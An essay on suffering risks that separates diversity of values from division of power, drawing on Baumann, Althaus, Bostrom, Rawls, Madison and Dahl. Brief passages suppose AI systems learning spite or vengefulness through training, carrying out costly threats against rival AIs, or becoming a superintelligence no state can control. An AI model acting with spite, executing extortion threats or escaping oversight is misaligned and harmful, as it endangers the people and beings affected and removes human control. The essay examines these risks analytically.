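# Diversity of values and division of power in arguments about suffering risks

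## Deliberately created suffering and the appeal to pluralism

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of events that would cause suffering on a cosmic scale. The idea comes from research on what could go wrong in the long-term future if humanity, or the machines it builds, spread beyond Earth and the number of beings able to suffer grew enormously. Some of these researchers worry most about suffering inflicted on purpose, by a future ruler or group that might torment others out of cruelty, as a punishment, or to carry out a threat. Discussions of how to prevent this often turn to pluralism, which some people regard as the best protection and others as part of the danger.

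### What counts as a suffering risk

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* repeats the usual definition of s-risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sets the threshold several orders of magnitude above all the suffering in the world today, which means something like a thousand times as much. By that standard factory farming is not an s-risk, although by 2020 people were killing about 70 billion land animals a year for meat.

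Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering would come about. An s-risk is incidental when the suffering is a by-product of something else that somebody wants. For example, a future economy might run on the labour of digital minds, and if such minds can suffer (philosophers disagree about this), their owners might not pay extra to prevent it. An s-risk is natural when no powerful agent is involved. Wild animals starving and falling ill on many planets, as they do on Earth, would be an example, but if humans had brought the animals there, Baumann would call the same suffering incidental. An s-risk is agential when an agent causes the suffering intentionally, for example if a dictator used advanced technology to torture his enemies for centuries.

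Nobody has direct evidence that an s-risk will occur, and the Center on Long-Term Risk concedes that most intelligent agents will want to shape the future for purposes other than creating suffering. It considers the worst s-risks much less likely than human extinction. Baumann describes his own scenarios as informed guesses and warns readers not to fixate on the most vivid one. However, history has many examples of each of the motives behind agential s-risks.

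### Why anyone would do it

Sadism is the simplest motive. Some people enjoy hurting others, and some future agents may too. Baumann hopes that they will be rare and that social pressure and the law will restrain them. But the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that sadism tends to occur together with narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a cold, manipulative disposition). People with all these traits may be unusually good at managing others and unusually keen on power, so even if sadists are rare overall, they could be considerably more common among those in power.

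Far more people believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Philosophers call this belief retributivism when it treats the offender's suffering as good in itself, rather than only as a way to deter or reform him. Althaus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* that most retributivists want to punish a fairly small number of serious offenders and do not want their pain to be extreme or permanent, though surveys find a minority who would go much further. Althaus and colleagues fear people who drop both limits, who count everyone outside their creed among the guilty and think no punishment is too long.

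Unlike a sadist, someone who makes a threat may not want suffering at all, only a concession. He says he will do something terrible unless the other side yields, and if it refuses, he must either carry out the threat or lose credibility. This can happen only if there is another party able to refuse, while sadism requires only victims. Baumann imagines agents making such threats during an escalating conflict or war. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that AI systems with different goals could end up in the same situation, even though carrying out the threat would leave every party worse off.

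Baumann also lists hatred between groups as a source of deliberate suffering. Hatred seems to give rise to the other motives more than it acts as a separate one, because people who hate an enemy may enjoy his pain, decide that he deserves it, or find it easier to threaten him with something monstrous.

AI systems might pick up some of these motives without anyone intending it. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that training could select for spite, or that a system might learn vengefulness by imitating human writing. It also describes a "near miss", in which designers try to make a system care about reducing suffering and a mistake reverses the aim. A similar but harmless reversal happened when OpenAI researchers tried to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, and a bug trained it to produce them instead.

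### Fanatics and malevolent actors

Cruel individuals seldom cause widespread harm without followers. Althaus and colleagues argue that ideological fanaticism supplies those followers, and they regard it as a major driver of most of the worst atrocities since 1800. They identify fanaticism by three features.

One mark of fanaticism is absolute certainty about facts and about right and wrong. The fanatic believes that some authority, whether a holy book, a leader or a party, cannot err. The Khmer Rouge taught this about Angkar, their ruling organisation. Someone who believes it sees doubters as wicked as well as wrong, and will not be persuaded by new evidence. A second mark is "Manichean tribalism", the division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them". "They" can be a very large group that includes people with similar ideologies. Stalin executed Trotskyists, and Islamic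 State murdered other Muslims for insufficient piety. The third mark is a willingness to use any means. If victory will redeem the world, almost any amount of violence seems justified. Hitler displayed all three marks in *Mein Kampf*, years before he held office.

The authors think that the most dangerous form needs all three, and they show why by removing one at a time. Their hypothetical "Bayesian Nazi" hates and is ready to kill but holds his beliefs as probabilities, so somebody could still talk him out of them. A person who is certain and violent but hates nobody has no reason to harm people en masse. A person who is certain and full of hatred but will not use force remains harmless. Strong conviction alone is not enough. Martin Luther King held views that were radical for his time, yet he stayed open to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and rejected violence.

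Althaus and colleagues offer the triad as a simple and memorable summary and grant that other frameworks would do. It is also a matter of degree. Most people are somewhat overconfident and somewhat partial to their own side, and fanatical movements contain plenty of careerists and frightened conformists alongside the believers. (Philosophers have another use for the word "fanaticism", for a willingness to stake everything on tiny probabilities of enormous value. That is an unrelated idea.)

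A malevolent actor is someone with strong sadistic, psychopathic, narcissistic or Machiavellian traits. An earlier, shorter post by Althaus, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, distinguishes malevolence, which is a matter of personality, from fanaticism, which is a matter of belief. The serial killer Ted Bundy, for example, was malevolent but had essentially no ideology. Many fanatics have fairly ordinary personalities and do terrible things out of sincere conviction. The easiest way to tell them apart is by their willingness to sacrifice themselves, since fanatics will often die for their cause, while malevolent people generally look after their own interests.

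Malevolent traits and fanaticism often occur in the same person. Stalin, Mao, Hitler and Pol Pot all combined an ideology with the personality to enforce it. Althaus and colleagues suspect that the two reinforce each other, because a cruel person finds an ideology that justifies cruelty, and the ideology brings him millions of followers who cannot see what he is like. They consider both dangers important but think fanaticism may be worse in some respects. Many people with malevolent traits wish they were different, while fanatics tend to approve of their own values on reflection. Fanatics also pursue their values systematically, whereas malevolent people are more opportunistic. Althaus and colleagues add that one could probably buy off a malevolent actor more easily than a fanatic. That last point is conjecture, and it is in tension with Althaus's earlier post, which groups sadists with retributivists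 as people who are hard to bargain with.

### Why intentions may come to matter more

Disease, hunger, accident and old age kill far more people today than hatred does. But Althaus and colleagues argue that, because of technology, people planning for the distant future should not expect cruelty to remain a minor problem.

Deaths from infection and starvation happen mostly because people lack the means to prevent them, so they are weak evidence of what anyone wanted. They have become rarer since 1800 as those means have improved. The paper extends this trend to technological maturity, a stage at which a civilisation has tremendous control over its surroundings and could prevent nearly all the harm that nature and accident now do. What the world contained would then depend mainly on what powerful agents had chosen to put there, and deliberate harm, a small part of the total today, could become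 the largest part. The paper draws a comparison with the law on killing, which treats murder as worse than manslaughter partly because murder reveals an intention, and an intention is a better guide to what the killer will do next.

Technology may also change who can act on such intentions. Until now, a person who wanted to hurt millions had to control a state first. Althaus and colleagues think that an individual or small group controlling a superintelligent, obedient AI might not need a state.

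A commenter on Althaus's earlier post doubted that technology pushes consistently in this direction. The commenter noted that factory farming came with technical progress and let people satisfy an old appetite more cheaply, but with much greater moral harm. The most efficient way to make AI systems obedient could likewise be to treat them terribly. Althaus agreed that there is no strong reason to expect progress to improve people's morals, and said that he probably worries about incidental s-risks more than most people in the field do. He still thought agential s-risks were worse, because an actor who places positive value on suffering would use great power to create more of it, while a selfish actor uses a painful method only when it is cheap and would accept a modest payment to use a gentler one.

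Althaus's reply answers only part of the objection. A civilisation in full control of its surroundings chooses its by-products as well as its aims, so the suffering it tolerates out of indifference also depends on its values. The argument from technological maturity therefore gives good reason to care about what powerful agents want. But it supports the conclusion that the wish to harm will cause more suffering than indifference only with Althaus's claim that people who want suffering will pursue it without a natural stopping point. That claim is plausible for a fanatic who thinks no punishment is severe enough, but less obviously true of anyone else.

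### Two intuitions about pluralism

Pluralism might either reduce or increase the risk that powerful agents deliberately create suffering. Some of these agents may want terrible things, but variety may protect us from them, since the world contains many peoples, faiths, parties and states, and no fanatic has ever ruled them all. However, rivals who disagree and cannot overrule one another may arm, make threats and fight, and failed threats are one way deliberate suffering comes about.

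Both intuitions came up in the comments on the 2026 essay. One commenter argued that a magic wand that abolished fanaticism would prevent the next Hitler but not the next Genghis Khan, who wanted an empire and did not need to think his enemies evil. The commenter blamed imbalance of power instead. Since even a benevolent ruler's values may drift, the commenter thought the safe course was to spread power out until others could keep the ruler in check. One of the authors replied that this would increase the danger, because destructive wars become more likely when many actors have comparable strength. The author thought the values of whoever holds power matter most.

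That exchange was mainly about power, but Baumann raised a similar alarm about values in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks*. He argued that when values diverge strongly, some actors are more likely to have very bad ones, compromise becomes harder, and conflicts between powerful factions may escalate to the worst outcomes. Diverse values alone can produce the first effect, since a population may include a few vengeful people even if one government rules everybody, but factions can escalate a conflict only if each has some power of its own. The Center for Reducing Suffering similarly puts "ideological polarization, fanaticism, and escalating conflicts" into a single item on a list of risk factors. That is reasonable in a list of warning signs, but it gives little help to someone deciding whether to change what people believe or who commands the weapons.

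The word "pluralism" makes the slide easy. Compare two sentences:

- "Pluralism will stop the fanatic, because most people reject his creed."
- "Pluralism will stop the fanatic, because his neighbours have armies too."

The sentence about creeds refers to value diversity, meaning how many value systems people hold and in what proportions. The sentence about armies refers to the division of power, meaning how far control over force and resources is split among actors who can act without each other's consent. Either sentence can be true while the other is false, since one world government could rule over every creed on Earth, and a dozen armed states could all teach the same creed.

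For each kind of pluralism, we should therefore ask whether it keeps a fanatic from doing what he wants, and whether it gives rivals the motive or the means to threaten one another with suffering.

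## Two separate questions: how values differ and who holds power

In longer arguments, people often lose the distinction between how values differ and who holds power, partly because "value pluralism" already has several meanings.

### Three meanings of value pluralism

Philosophers use the phrase for a theory about what is valuable, the fact that people disagree about what is valuable, and the view that a society should tolerate that disagreement.

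According to value pluralism, there are many moral values, such as liberty, friendship and happiness, and they are not all forms of one "supervalue". Monists think they are. For example, a utilitarian who believes that only pleasure is good in itself is a monist, and has to explain the value of friendship by the pleasure it brings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) adds that pluralism is not relativism. A pluralist need not regard all value systems as equally true, and can tell a torturer that he is wrong.

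The theory's best-known defender was Isaiah Berlin, a philosopher and historian of ideas at Oxford. He thought that liberty can conflict with equality, and mercy with justice, and that there is no common measure for weighing one against the other. He considered the idea of a perfect society in which all good things fit together incoherent. People cite Berlin against fanatics because someone who thinks every choice means giving up something of real value will find it hard to believe in a final victory that would justify any number of deaths. Berlin himself used the theory to argue against imposing the "right" answer by force.

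But philosophers disagree about whether value pluralism supports liberalism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its entry on Berlin. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen held a very similar view and was a conservative critic of John Stuart Mill's liberalism. Berlin also believed that our first duty, when values conflict, is to avoid extremes of suffering. He took that from his humanism, a separate commitment that someone could reject while accepting his account of how values conflict.

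We cannot infer how much people disagree from a theory about values. Everyone in a country could accept Berlin's theory and strike the same balance between liberty and equality. Another country might contain several creeds, each with its own single supreme good, and no pluralists in Berlin's sense.

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1987) called the variety of religious, philosophical and moral doctrines in modern democracies "the fact of pluralism". He believed this variety was permanent, because people with free institutions will keep reaching different conclusions, and a government could hold them all to one doctrine only by oppression. This is an observation about societies and leaves open whether values are ultimately one or many, so Yumatle (2015), in *Pluralism*, classes it as "cultural" rather than philosophical pluralism.

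Rawls was later more specific about the disagreement he meant. In a passage of *Political Liberalism* quoted in the blog post *Rawls on political liberalism* (2011), he wrote that modern democracies contain "a pluralism of incompatible yet reasonable comprehensive doctrines", and not just any mixture of doctrines. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) requires a reasonable doctrine to accept constitutional democracy, and reasonable citizens to offer one another terms that the others could accept as free and equal people. His example of a failure is the theologian Michael Servetus, whom the authorities in Calvin's Geneva burned for heresy in 1553. Servetus could understand why Calvin wanted to burn him, but nobody could expect him to accept the reason. People who see politics as a struggle between friend and foe also fall outside "reasonable pluralism". Applying Rawls's hopeful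 conclusions about reasonable pluralism to diversity in general therefore assumes that there are no fanatics.

The third meaning is tolerance, which requires disapproval, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration* entry. Someone who likes his neighbours' beliefs, or doesn't care about them, has nothing to tolerate. A tolerant person thinks his neighbours are wrong, has reasons for leaving them alone that outweigh his objection, and recognises some limit beyond which he would interfere. Tolerance must also be willing, so people who put up with a rival faith only because they are too weak to suppress it are not tolerating it. A powerless minority can still be tolerant if it would leave the others alone even after gaining the power to stop them.

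### Ten fanatical sects

Suppose that ten sects of equal size share a country, and that each is fanatical in the sense given earlier and has the other nine as its enemies. This country is very diverse, but hardly anyone in it is tolerant. Most of the sects would probably also reject Berlin's theory, since each recognises a single infallible authority. But accepting the theory would not make them safe, because a sect might believe that honour, purity and obedience are separate ultimate goods and still want to kill everyone who lacks them.

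Real fanatics behave rather like this. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that communists denounce religious fundamentalism as reactionary superstition, while religious fanatics condemn communism as godless materialism. Rival fanatics can still cooperate when it suits them, as Stalin and Hitler did for almost two years before Hitler broke their pact.

The ten sects might keep a similar peace as long as none of them could win a war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the "coexistence" form of toleration, in which groups of roughly equal strength put up with one another because fighting would leave them worse off. Its example is the Peace of Augsburg of 1555, between Catholic and Lutheran princes in Germany. Toleration can also take a "permission" form, in which one authority lets a minority practise its faith on the authority's conditions. The French crown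 gave Protestants this kind of permission in the Edict of Nantes of 1598, and Louis XIV withdrew it in 1685.

Rawls calls a peace that depends on the balance of forces a *modus vivendi*. He tests whether a peace is more durable than that by asking what each group would do if it became dominant. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and repress heresy, so whichever side became dominant would have ended toleration. Rawls contrasts this with an "overlapping consensus", in which people of different faiths and philosophies support the same basic liberties, each for their own moral reasons, and keep supporting them when their own side grows stronger. Groups that pass this test would be fairly safe to trust with power. The ten sects all fail it, and only their rivals' strength restrains them. Rawls adds that intolerant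 groups do little damage while they are a small minority, so a group's size matters as well as its beliefs.

### One decision-maker at the top

Writers on the long-term future call the extreme case of undivided power a "singleton", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach, but two civilisations too far apart ever to affect each other could both be singletons.

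Bostrom's examples have little else in common. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody had the power to thwart, or a human mind uploaded to a computer and enhanced until it took over the world.

The inhabitants of a singleton may be alike or diverse. Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic", and compares it to a liberal democratic state, where many different kinds of people pursue their own goals. A superintelligent machine might guarantee security and otherwise go almost unnoticed, or it might even increase the diversity of its population if that served its purposes. A dictator might allow only one creed. We can therefore know that a world is a singleton, with one agency holding final authority, without knowing what its inhabitants believe or what that agency wants.

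People who study relations between states make a similar distinction. They call a world with one great power unipolar, with two bipolar, and with more than two multipolar. The Munich Security Conference, in its 2025 report, distinguishes this from "ideological" polarity, which concerns the ideas that the great powers promote. After the Cold War the world was unipolar in both senses, because the United States was far stronger than any other state and liberal ideas had few serious rivals. According to the report, that ideological unity has gone, but the United States still accounts for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending. It suggests that ideological polarity may have the more dramatic consequences.

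### Two measures and four worlds

A little arithmetic helps to keep the two apart. To measure value diversity, let *v* be the share of people who hold a given creed. Square each creed's share, add up the squares and subtract the total from one:

V = 1 − Σv²

V is the probability that two people picked at random hold different creeds. If everybody agrees, V is 0. With ten equal creeds, each share is 0.1 and each square is 0.01, so the squares add up to 0.1 and V is 0.9. V depends on the sizes of the creeds as well as their number. If one creed has 91 per cent of the people and nine others have 1 per cent each, V is only about 0.17.

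To measure the concentration of power, let *p* be the share of power that each independent actor controls, and add up the squares:

C = Σp²

One ruler with all the power gives a C of 1, and ten equally powerful states give 0.1. Ecologists use the formula for V to measure the variety of species in a habitat, and competition authorities use the formula for C to judge whether a few firms dominate a market.

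| World | Value diversity (V) | Concentration of power (C) |
|---|---|---|
| One government over ten equal creeds | 0.9 | 1 |
| Ten equal states that share one creed | 0 | 0.1 |
| Ten equal states, each with its own creed | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| One state with one creed | 0 | 1 |

Diversity of values and division of power can vary separately. People usually picture a pluralistic world as ten states with ten creeds, and the opposite they fear as one state with one creed. If those were the only possibilities, the distinction would hardly matter, because a world would always have both kinds of pluralism or neither. But a single government could rule over ten creeds, whether it was Bostrom's democratic republic or an emperor who had conquered ten peoples and let them keep their religions. Many states could also share one creed. The Catholic kingdoms of medieval Europe came fairly close to this, and they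 often fought one another.

### Ruling values

The emperor and the republic have the same V and the same C, but most people would much rather live under one than the other. To tell them apart, we need a third quantity, the ruling values. These are the creeds of those who hold power, each weighted by the share of power its followers control.

If one creed seizes the government of a population split equally among ten creeds, its share of the ruling values is 1 and the other nine have a share of 0, even though they make up 90 per cent of the population. If all ten share the government equally, each has a share of 0.1. One creed can also rule everywhere in a world of many states. Ten countries might each have a thoroughly mixed population but rulers who all belong to the same creed, in which case V would be 0.9 and C would be 0.1.

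The diversity of the ruling values could be calculated in the same way as V, but which creeds rule usually matters more than how many. In a world with only one government, where 99 per cent of people are peaceful and 1 per cent are fanatics, V is about 0.02 and C is 1 whether the fanatics or the peaceful majority hold power.

Ideological fanatics today appear to have a much smaller share of power than of the population, which is more comforting than the reverse. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* very roughly estimates that between 500 million and a billion people, or 6 to 12 per cent of humanity, are ideological fanatics. The estimate rests mainly on surveys about support for violence, and people may express such support without meaning it. The essay counts only three authoritarian states that fanatical ideologies clearly govern: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together they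 produce about 0.5 per cent of the world's GDP, though GDP is a crude measure of power and fanatics elsewhere have some influence too.

It is also hard to infer the values of those in power from official doctrine. The Chinese Communist Party has over 100 million members, but the same authors guess that only 5 to 25 per cent are true believers, and they cite a Pew Research Center analysis which found that 40 per cent of members believe in feng shui. Counting all the party's power as Marxist would therefore misrepresent the values of China's rulers.

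In a democracy, the ruling values may not match the population's, even if every citizen has one vote. If 51 per cent of voters always vote together and the majority decides everything, that bloc's share of the ruling values is close to 1. Constitutional checks can return some of that share to the minority.

### What the measures leave out

V's most serious fault is that it depends only on how many people hold each creed, so it does not reflect how the creeds regard one another. Rawls's examples show how badly this can mislead. He illustrates an overlapping consensus with three groups: believers whose faith teaches toleration, followers of a liberal philosophy such as Kant's or Mill's, and people who support democratic principles without any wider doctrine behind them. If the groups are equal in size, V is about 0.67. A sixteenth-century country split evenly between Catholics and Protestants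 has a V of 0.5. The more diverse society is much safer, because its members support one another's liberties and the Catholics and Protestants do not.

One could improve the formula by giving more weight to pairs of creeds that are further apart, as some indices of social polarization do. But this distance is hard to measure, because followers of creeds that look very similar to an outsider, as Stalin's communism and Trotsky's did, can be deadly enemies.

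C has weaknesses of its own. The United States accounts for almost 40 per cent of military spending, and squaring that share adds nearly 0.16 to C. China spends less than half as much and adds less than 0.04. If all the other countries have only small shares, C for military spending is between 0.15 and 0.2. Six equal powers would produce about the same figure, but a world of six equals has no natural leader and would probably behave quite differently from a world with one very large power, one large rival and many smaller states.

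The answer also depends on what we count as power. The Munich Security Conference notes that the dollar is still the dominant currency, so finance looks unipolar. Russia is America's only equal in nuclear weapons, though its economy is far smaller. The BRICS group (originally Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) overtook the G7 in economic output in 2018, at least after adjusting for price differences between countries. Scholars disagree about whether the world is unipolar, bipolar, multipolar or none of these. V and C are therefore most useful for comparing imaginary worlds and for checking whether an argument has confused the two, and they are not reliable to two decimal places.

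### Two kings who want the same thing

Whether shared values prevent conflict depends on what "shared" means. Suppose that two kings, Alfred and Bertrand, each want to rule the same island. Asked what they value most, both answer, "That I should rule." Their answers are the same, but "I" refers to a different person in each, so they want incompatible outcomes. Hobbes observed in *Leviathan* that if two men desire the same thing and cannot both enjoy it, "they become enemies".

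The kings' values are self-regarding, meaning that they favour whoever holds them. Values are impartial if they rank outcomes the same way whoever holds them. Two doctors who want as few patients as possible to die may disagree about which drug to use, but they want the same result, and evidence about the drugs could settle the disagreement. Berlin (1969) was describing such people in *Two Concepts of Liberty* when he wrote that, where ends are agreed, "the only questions left are those of means", and that these are technical, not political. This applies to the doctors but not to the kings, who would state their ends in the same words but want different outcomes.

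Hobbes attributed "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power" to all mankind, not just to kings. He thought this desire came not only from greed but also from people's wish to be sure of satisfying their future desires as well as their present ones, so even a man with modest tastes has a reason to want more power. Hobbes may not have meant this as the whole truth about human nature. In Rawls's reading, he did not believe that people were purely selfish, but considered the assumption accurate enough for his political purposes.

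For the purposes of V, two people share a creed only if their values lead them to rank the same outcomes in the same order. The slogan "My nation should come first" therefore expresses a different creed in each country, and a world of ten nationalist states has a V of 0.9. Believers who want "the true faith" to prevail can share a creed, because that goal favors no believer over another. But two princes of that faith have different creeds if each believes that God has chosen him to lead it.

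If applied strictly, the rule would put V close to 1 everywhere, because nearly everybody favours themselves and their families to some extent. It makes more sense to apply it only to what people want political power to be used for. Even then, a V of exactly 0 is an idealisation, because the rulers of ten states with the same creed might still disagree about which of them should be in charge, even if they agreed about everything else.

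The same point helps explain a puzzling part of Bostrom's definition. Bostrom thinks a singleton could arise without any central government if all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values or goals, because together they would make up a single "agency" in his broad sense. Ten states with one creed might thus be a singleton, although their C in the table is only 0.1. This can be right only if the shared values are impartial. If every culture wanted to dominate all the others, nobody would call them a single agency.

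Impartial values are not quite enough either, because ten states that want the same result may still distrust one another or disagree about the facts. Bostrom considers the ability to solve global coordination problems the one essential property that all singletons share. It seems best, then, to count like-minded states as ten actors until they can reliably decide together, and as one after that. Bostrom also imagines a moral code that tells its followers to favor one another. Once enough people had joined, even those who did not believe in the code might find it in their interest to follow it. They would then behave alike without having the same values, and V could stay high.

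### Does the distinction collapse?

A critic might object to giving a democratic world republic the same C as a dictatorship. On this view, a government is liberal because nobody in it has all the power. Voters can dismiss ministers, courts can overrule them, and parties, churches, unions and newspapers all have influence. Some political scientists call this "pluralism". In the 1950s and 1960s, as Yumatle explains, Robert Dahl and others described American politics as a contest among many interest groups whose bargaining power tended to balance out, though opponents replied that some groups had far more power than others. If one person took all that power, the government would no longer be liberal. The critic concludes that a tolerant government is one form of divided power, so how values differ and who holds power are not separate questions.

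The objection treats two different arrangements as one. In the first, independent actors can each act without the others' consent, as France can move its army without Brazil's permission. In the second, people each have a part in a single procedure, as a senator, a judge and a president do. In a working constitution, neither the senator nor the judge can send the army anywhere. They may disagree bitterly, but the procedure produces one result, even if that is to do nothing, and the losers go along with it. Many people can therefore share in making a single decision. Rawls writes that democratic citizens exercise ultimate political power "as a collective body", and Bostrom allows a singleton's inhabitants or their elected representatives to decide its goals.

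C counts independent actors, so it is 1 for both the republic and the dictatorship. They differ in their ruling values. The republic's voters, courts and parties affect whose values the government acts on, while the dictator's subjects do not. The critic is right that this kind of division matters a great deal, but it has different effects from a division among armed states. If a government votes to treat prisoners cruelly, the party that lost the vote can protest, go to court and campaign for the next election, but it cannot send troops to free the prisoners, as an independent state could. If the cruel party loses the vote instead, it cannot open its own prison camps, which an independent state could also do.

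The critic could make a weaker claim, that diversity of values and division of power differ in meaning but always occur together in practice. Rawls's work offers some support for this. He believed that only oppression could keep everyone to one creed. He also accepted Kant's view that a world state would either be an oppressive autocracy or suffer endless civil wars, open or latent, between regions and peoples, so he would have sought principles for regulating a confederation of separate states. If Kant was right, a tolerant world government over ten creeds would not last long.

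That may be so, but it is a prediction about how power and belief affect each other, and stating or testing it requires separate words for the two. The prediction is also uncertain. Bostrom considers it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he thinks surveillance and other security technologies might make one permanently stable. Such technologies could prevent the civil wars Kant predicted but not the autocracy.

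Some real institutions fall between the two arrangements. The American states took part in a single federal procedure until the winter of 1860–61, when several left it and raised an army. The European Union is even harder to classify. Its foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, said in December 2024, "We are a great power if we act together". But its member states have their own armies, and any one of them can block a common decision on most questions of foreign policy.

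An assembly in which every member has a veto is a single procedure, but its members can still put pressure on one another much as independent states do. A member cannot act alone, but it can stop the others from acting and use that to bargain. For example, it might block famine relief until the others gave in to an unrelated demand. The five members of the United Nations Security Council that have a veto also have nuclear weapons, and they can act outside the Council if they dislike what happens inside it.

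In doubtful cases we can ask what a member could do after losing a vote. A member that could only comply and try again later is part of a single actor, but one that could carry on alone with its own forces should count separately in C, whatever the constitution says. A general whose soldiers would follow him against the government is therefore an independent actor, and so is a private group with a superintelligent AI that the state cannot control. This test is consistent with Bostrom's definition of a singleton, which must be able to prevent internal threats to its supremacy. A world federation that could not stop its members from breaking away would not qualify. For a federation of ten equal members, C is 1 if they would all obey a vote that went against them and 0.1 if none of them would. Someone who does not know which is true should check whether their argument works with both figures.

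## What restrains a fanatic inside a single government

Suppose a single government holds all the power, so that C is 1, and some of its citizens are fanatics. No outside army could stop them, so citizens of other creeds could protect people only through politics. James Madison made the classic argument that they can do so in 1787, when he was defending the proposed American constitution in the New York newspapers.

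### Madison's large republic

Madison's *The Federalist 10* is about "faction", by which he meant any group of citizens, majority or minority, whose shared passion or interest sets them against the rights of others or the good of the community. A fanatical movement is a faction in this sense, but so is a group of debtors who want to cancel their debts.

Madison considered two ways to remove the causes of faction and rejected both. He thought that abolishing liberty would be worse than faction itself, and that giving every citizen the same opinions, passions and interests was impossible. People reason imperfectly, grow attached to their own conclusions and own different amounts of property, so free people will always disagree. He therefore did not hope to bring V down to zero, and looked for a way to make disagreement safe.

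Minority factions worried Madison less, because the majority can outvote them. They might "clog the administration" or "convulse the society", but they could not carry out their violence through constitutional procedures. A majority could do so, unless something kept its members from sharing the same unjust wish at the same time or from acting on it together. Madison did not expect morality or religion to be enough. He wrote that they often fail to restrain individuals and have even less effect on people in large groups.

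Madison thought that in a small direct democracy the same passion will often seize most of the citizens, who are already gathered in one assembly. Electing representatives may help, since voters might choose wise ones, but he conceded that "men of factious tempers" might win office by intrigue and then betray the people. He relied mainly on size, because a larger country contains more groups, which makes a majority less likely to share a motive to oppress the rest. Even if a majority had such a motive, its members would find it harder to discover how many they were and to act together. People who know their plan is unjust also distrust one another, and this holds them back more when the plan needs more people. A sect might take over the politics of one state, but he thought the variety of sects across the Union would keep the national government safe.

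A small calculation illustrates the effect of variety, although Madison gave no numbers. Suppose that a country consists of equal groups, that each has a 30 per cent chance of supporting some cruel law, and that they make up their minds independently. With three groups, two must agree, and the chance of that is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 0.22

With five groups the chance of a majority falls to 16 per cent, and with eleven to 8 per cent. But if each group is more likely than not to support the law, adding groups makes a majority more likely. At 60 per cent each, the chance rises from 65 per cent with three groups to 75 per cent with eleven. These figures assume that the groups decide independently. A lost war or an economic depression can frighten all eleven groups at once, and they may then behave more like one.

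### Separated powers and many sects

Three months later, in *The Federalist 51*, Madison turned to the danger from rulers. (Alexander Hamilton also claimed authorship, but the internal evidence points to Madison.) Madison wanted to split the government into departments, give each the legal means to resist the others, and rely on officials' desire to protect their own positions. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. The American system also divided authority between the federal government and the states.

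These partitions do not stop one part of society from oppressing another, so Madison returned to the danger of an oppressive majority. A hereditary king might protect minorities, but Madison called this a "precarious security", since a ruler who does not depend on society may side with the majority or turn on everyone. He preferred a society with so many kinds of citizen that an unjust majority would be very unlikely. He argued that a multiplicity of interests could protect civil rights just as "the multiplicity of sects" already protected religious freedom.

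Madison relied on both diversity and separated powers, but separated powers would be the weaker restraint on a fanatic because they depend on officials who want to keep their authority. Someone who believes that his leader is infallible may gladly give it up, and a legislature full of such people would vote to abolish itself. Diversity among the voters makes it harder for such people to win control of the legislature.

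Half a century before Madison, Voltaire made a similar claim about religion. In *Letters on the English* (1733), he described Jews, Muslims and Christians trading together in London and giving "the name of infidel to none but bankrupts". He thought England's government might well become arbitrary if there were only one religion. If there were two, "the people would cut one another's throats", but because there were so many, everyone lived in peace. If he was right, diversity does not make a country steadily safer, because going from one creed to two equal ones raises V from 0 to 0.5 but may cause a civil war.

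England does not support Voltaire's remark very well. The Church of England was the dominant and official church, headed by the monarch, according to the Voltaire Foundation's *Religion in eighteenth-century England*. Protestant dissenters were only about 6 per cent of the population, so V for religion was probably below 0.2. The law barred Catholics from public office, and the Toleration Act of 1689 did not protect them or people who denied the Trinity. Voltaire was mostly looking at a large, secure church that put up with small ones. His traders also had a practical reason to get along, which two congregations fighting over one cathedral would lack.

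### Dahl's criticism

In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), Robert Dahl restated Madison's theory as a set of hypotheses. The central one is that any individual or group will tyrannise over others if no external check restrains it. An external check is any reward or penalty that comes from someone else. Such checks need not come from a constitution. A party leader may hold back because a court would overrule him, or because unions would strike, churches would denounce him or his allies would leave.

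Dahl argued in the chapter *Polyarchal Democracy* that Americans put too much faith in constitutional checks and too little in these social checks. He used "polyarchy" for real systems that come reasonably close to a democratic ideal, in which votes count equally, anyone can propose an alternative, and leaders who lose an election leave office. Without certain social prerequisites, he wrote, "no constitutional arrangements can produce a nontyrannical republic". He cited the history of many Latin American states as evidence. He thought strengthening one of the prerequisites might do far more for democracy than any particular constitutional design.

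Dahl valued bargaining among many interest groups, but he also thought democracy required agreement on the rules. The bargaining was what separated polyarchy, or government by "minorities", from dictatorship, or government by a minority, as Krouse (1982) explains in *Polyarchy & Participation*. Dahl even suggested that democracy becomes more secure as people agree more about policy, because people who lose badly under the rules will come to oppose them. According to Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' notes on political science, he thought democracy could not cope with two equal groups holding strong and opposite views, as in the American Civil War. Dahl's safe society therefore has many interests and organisations but broadly shared basic values, so a society of ten fanatical sects would not meet his requirements.

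Apathy is another, less comfortable safeguard in Dahl's early work. He cited evidence that Americans of lower social class tended to be more authoritarian and less active in politics. He feared that polyarchy would eventually decline if more of them took part. Krouse objects that Dahl could have looked to political education instead, especially since Dahl himself listed training in democratic norms among the conditions of polyarchy. Apathy is also an unreliable safeguard, because fanatical movements are good at getting apathetic people involved.

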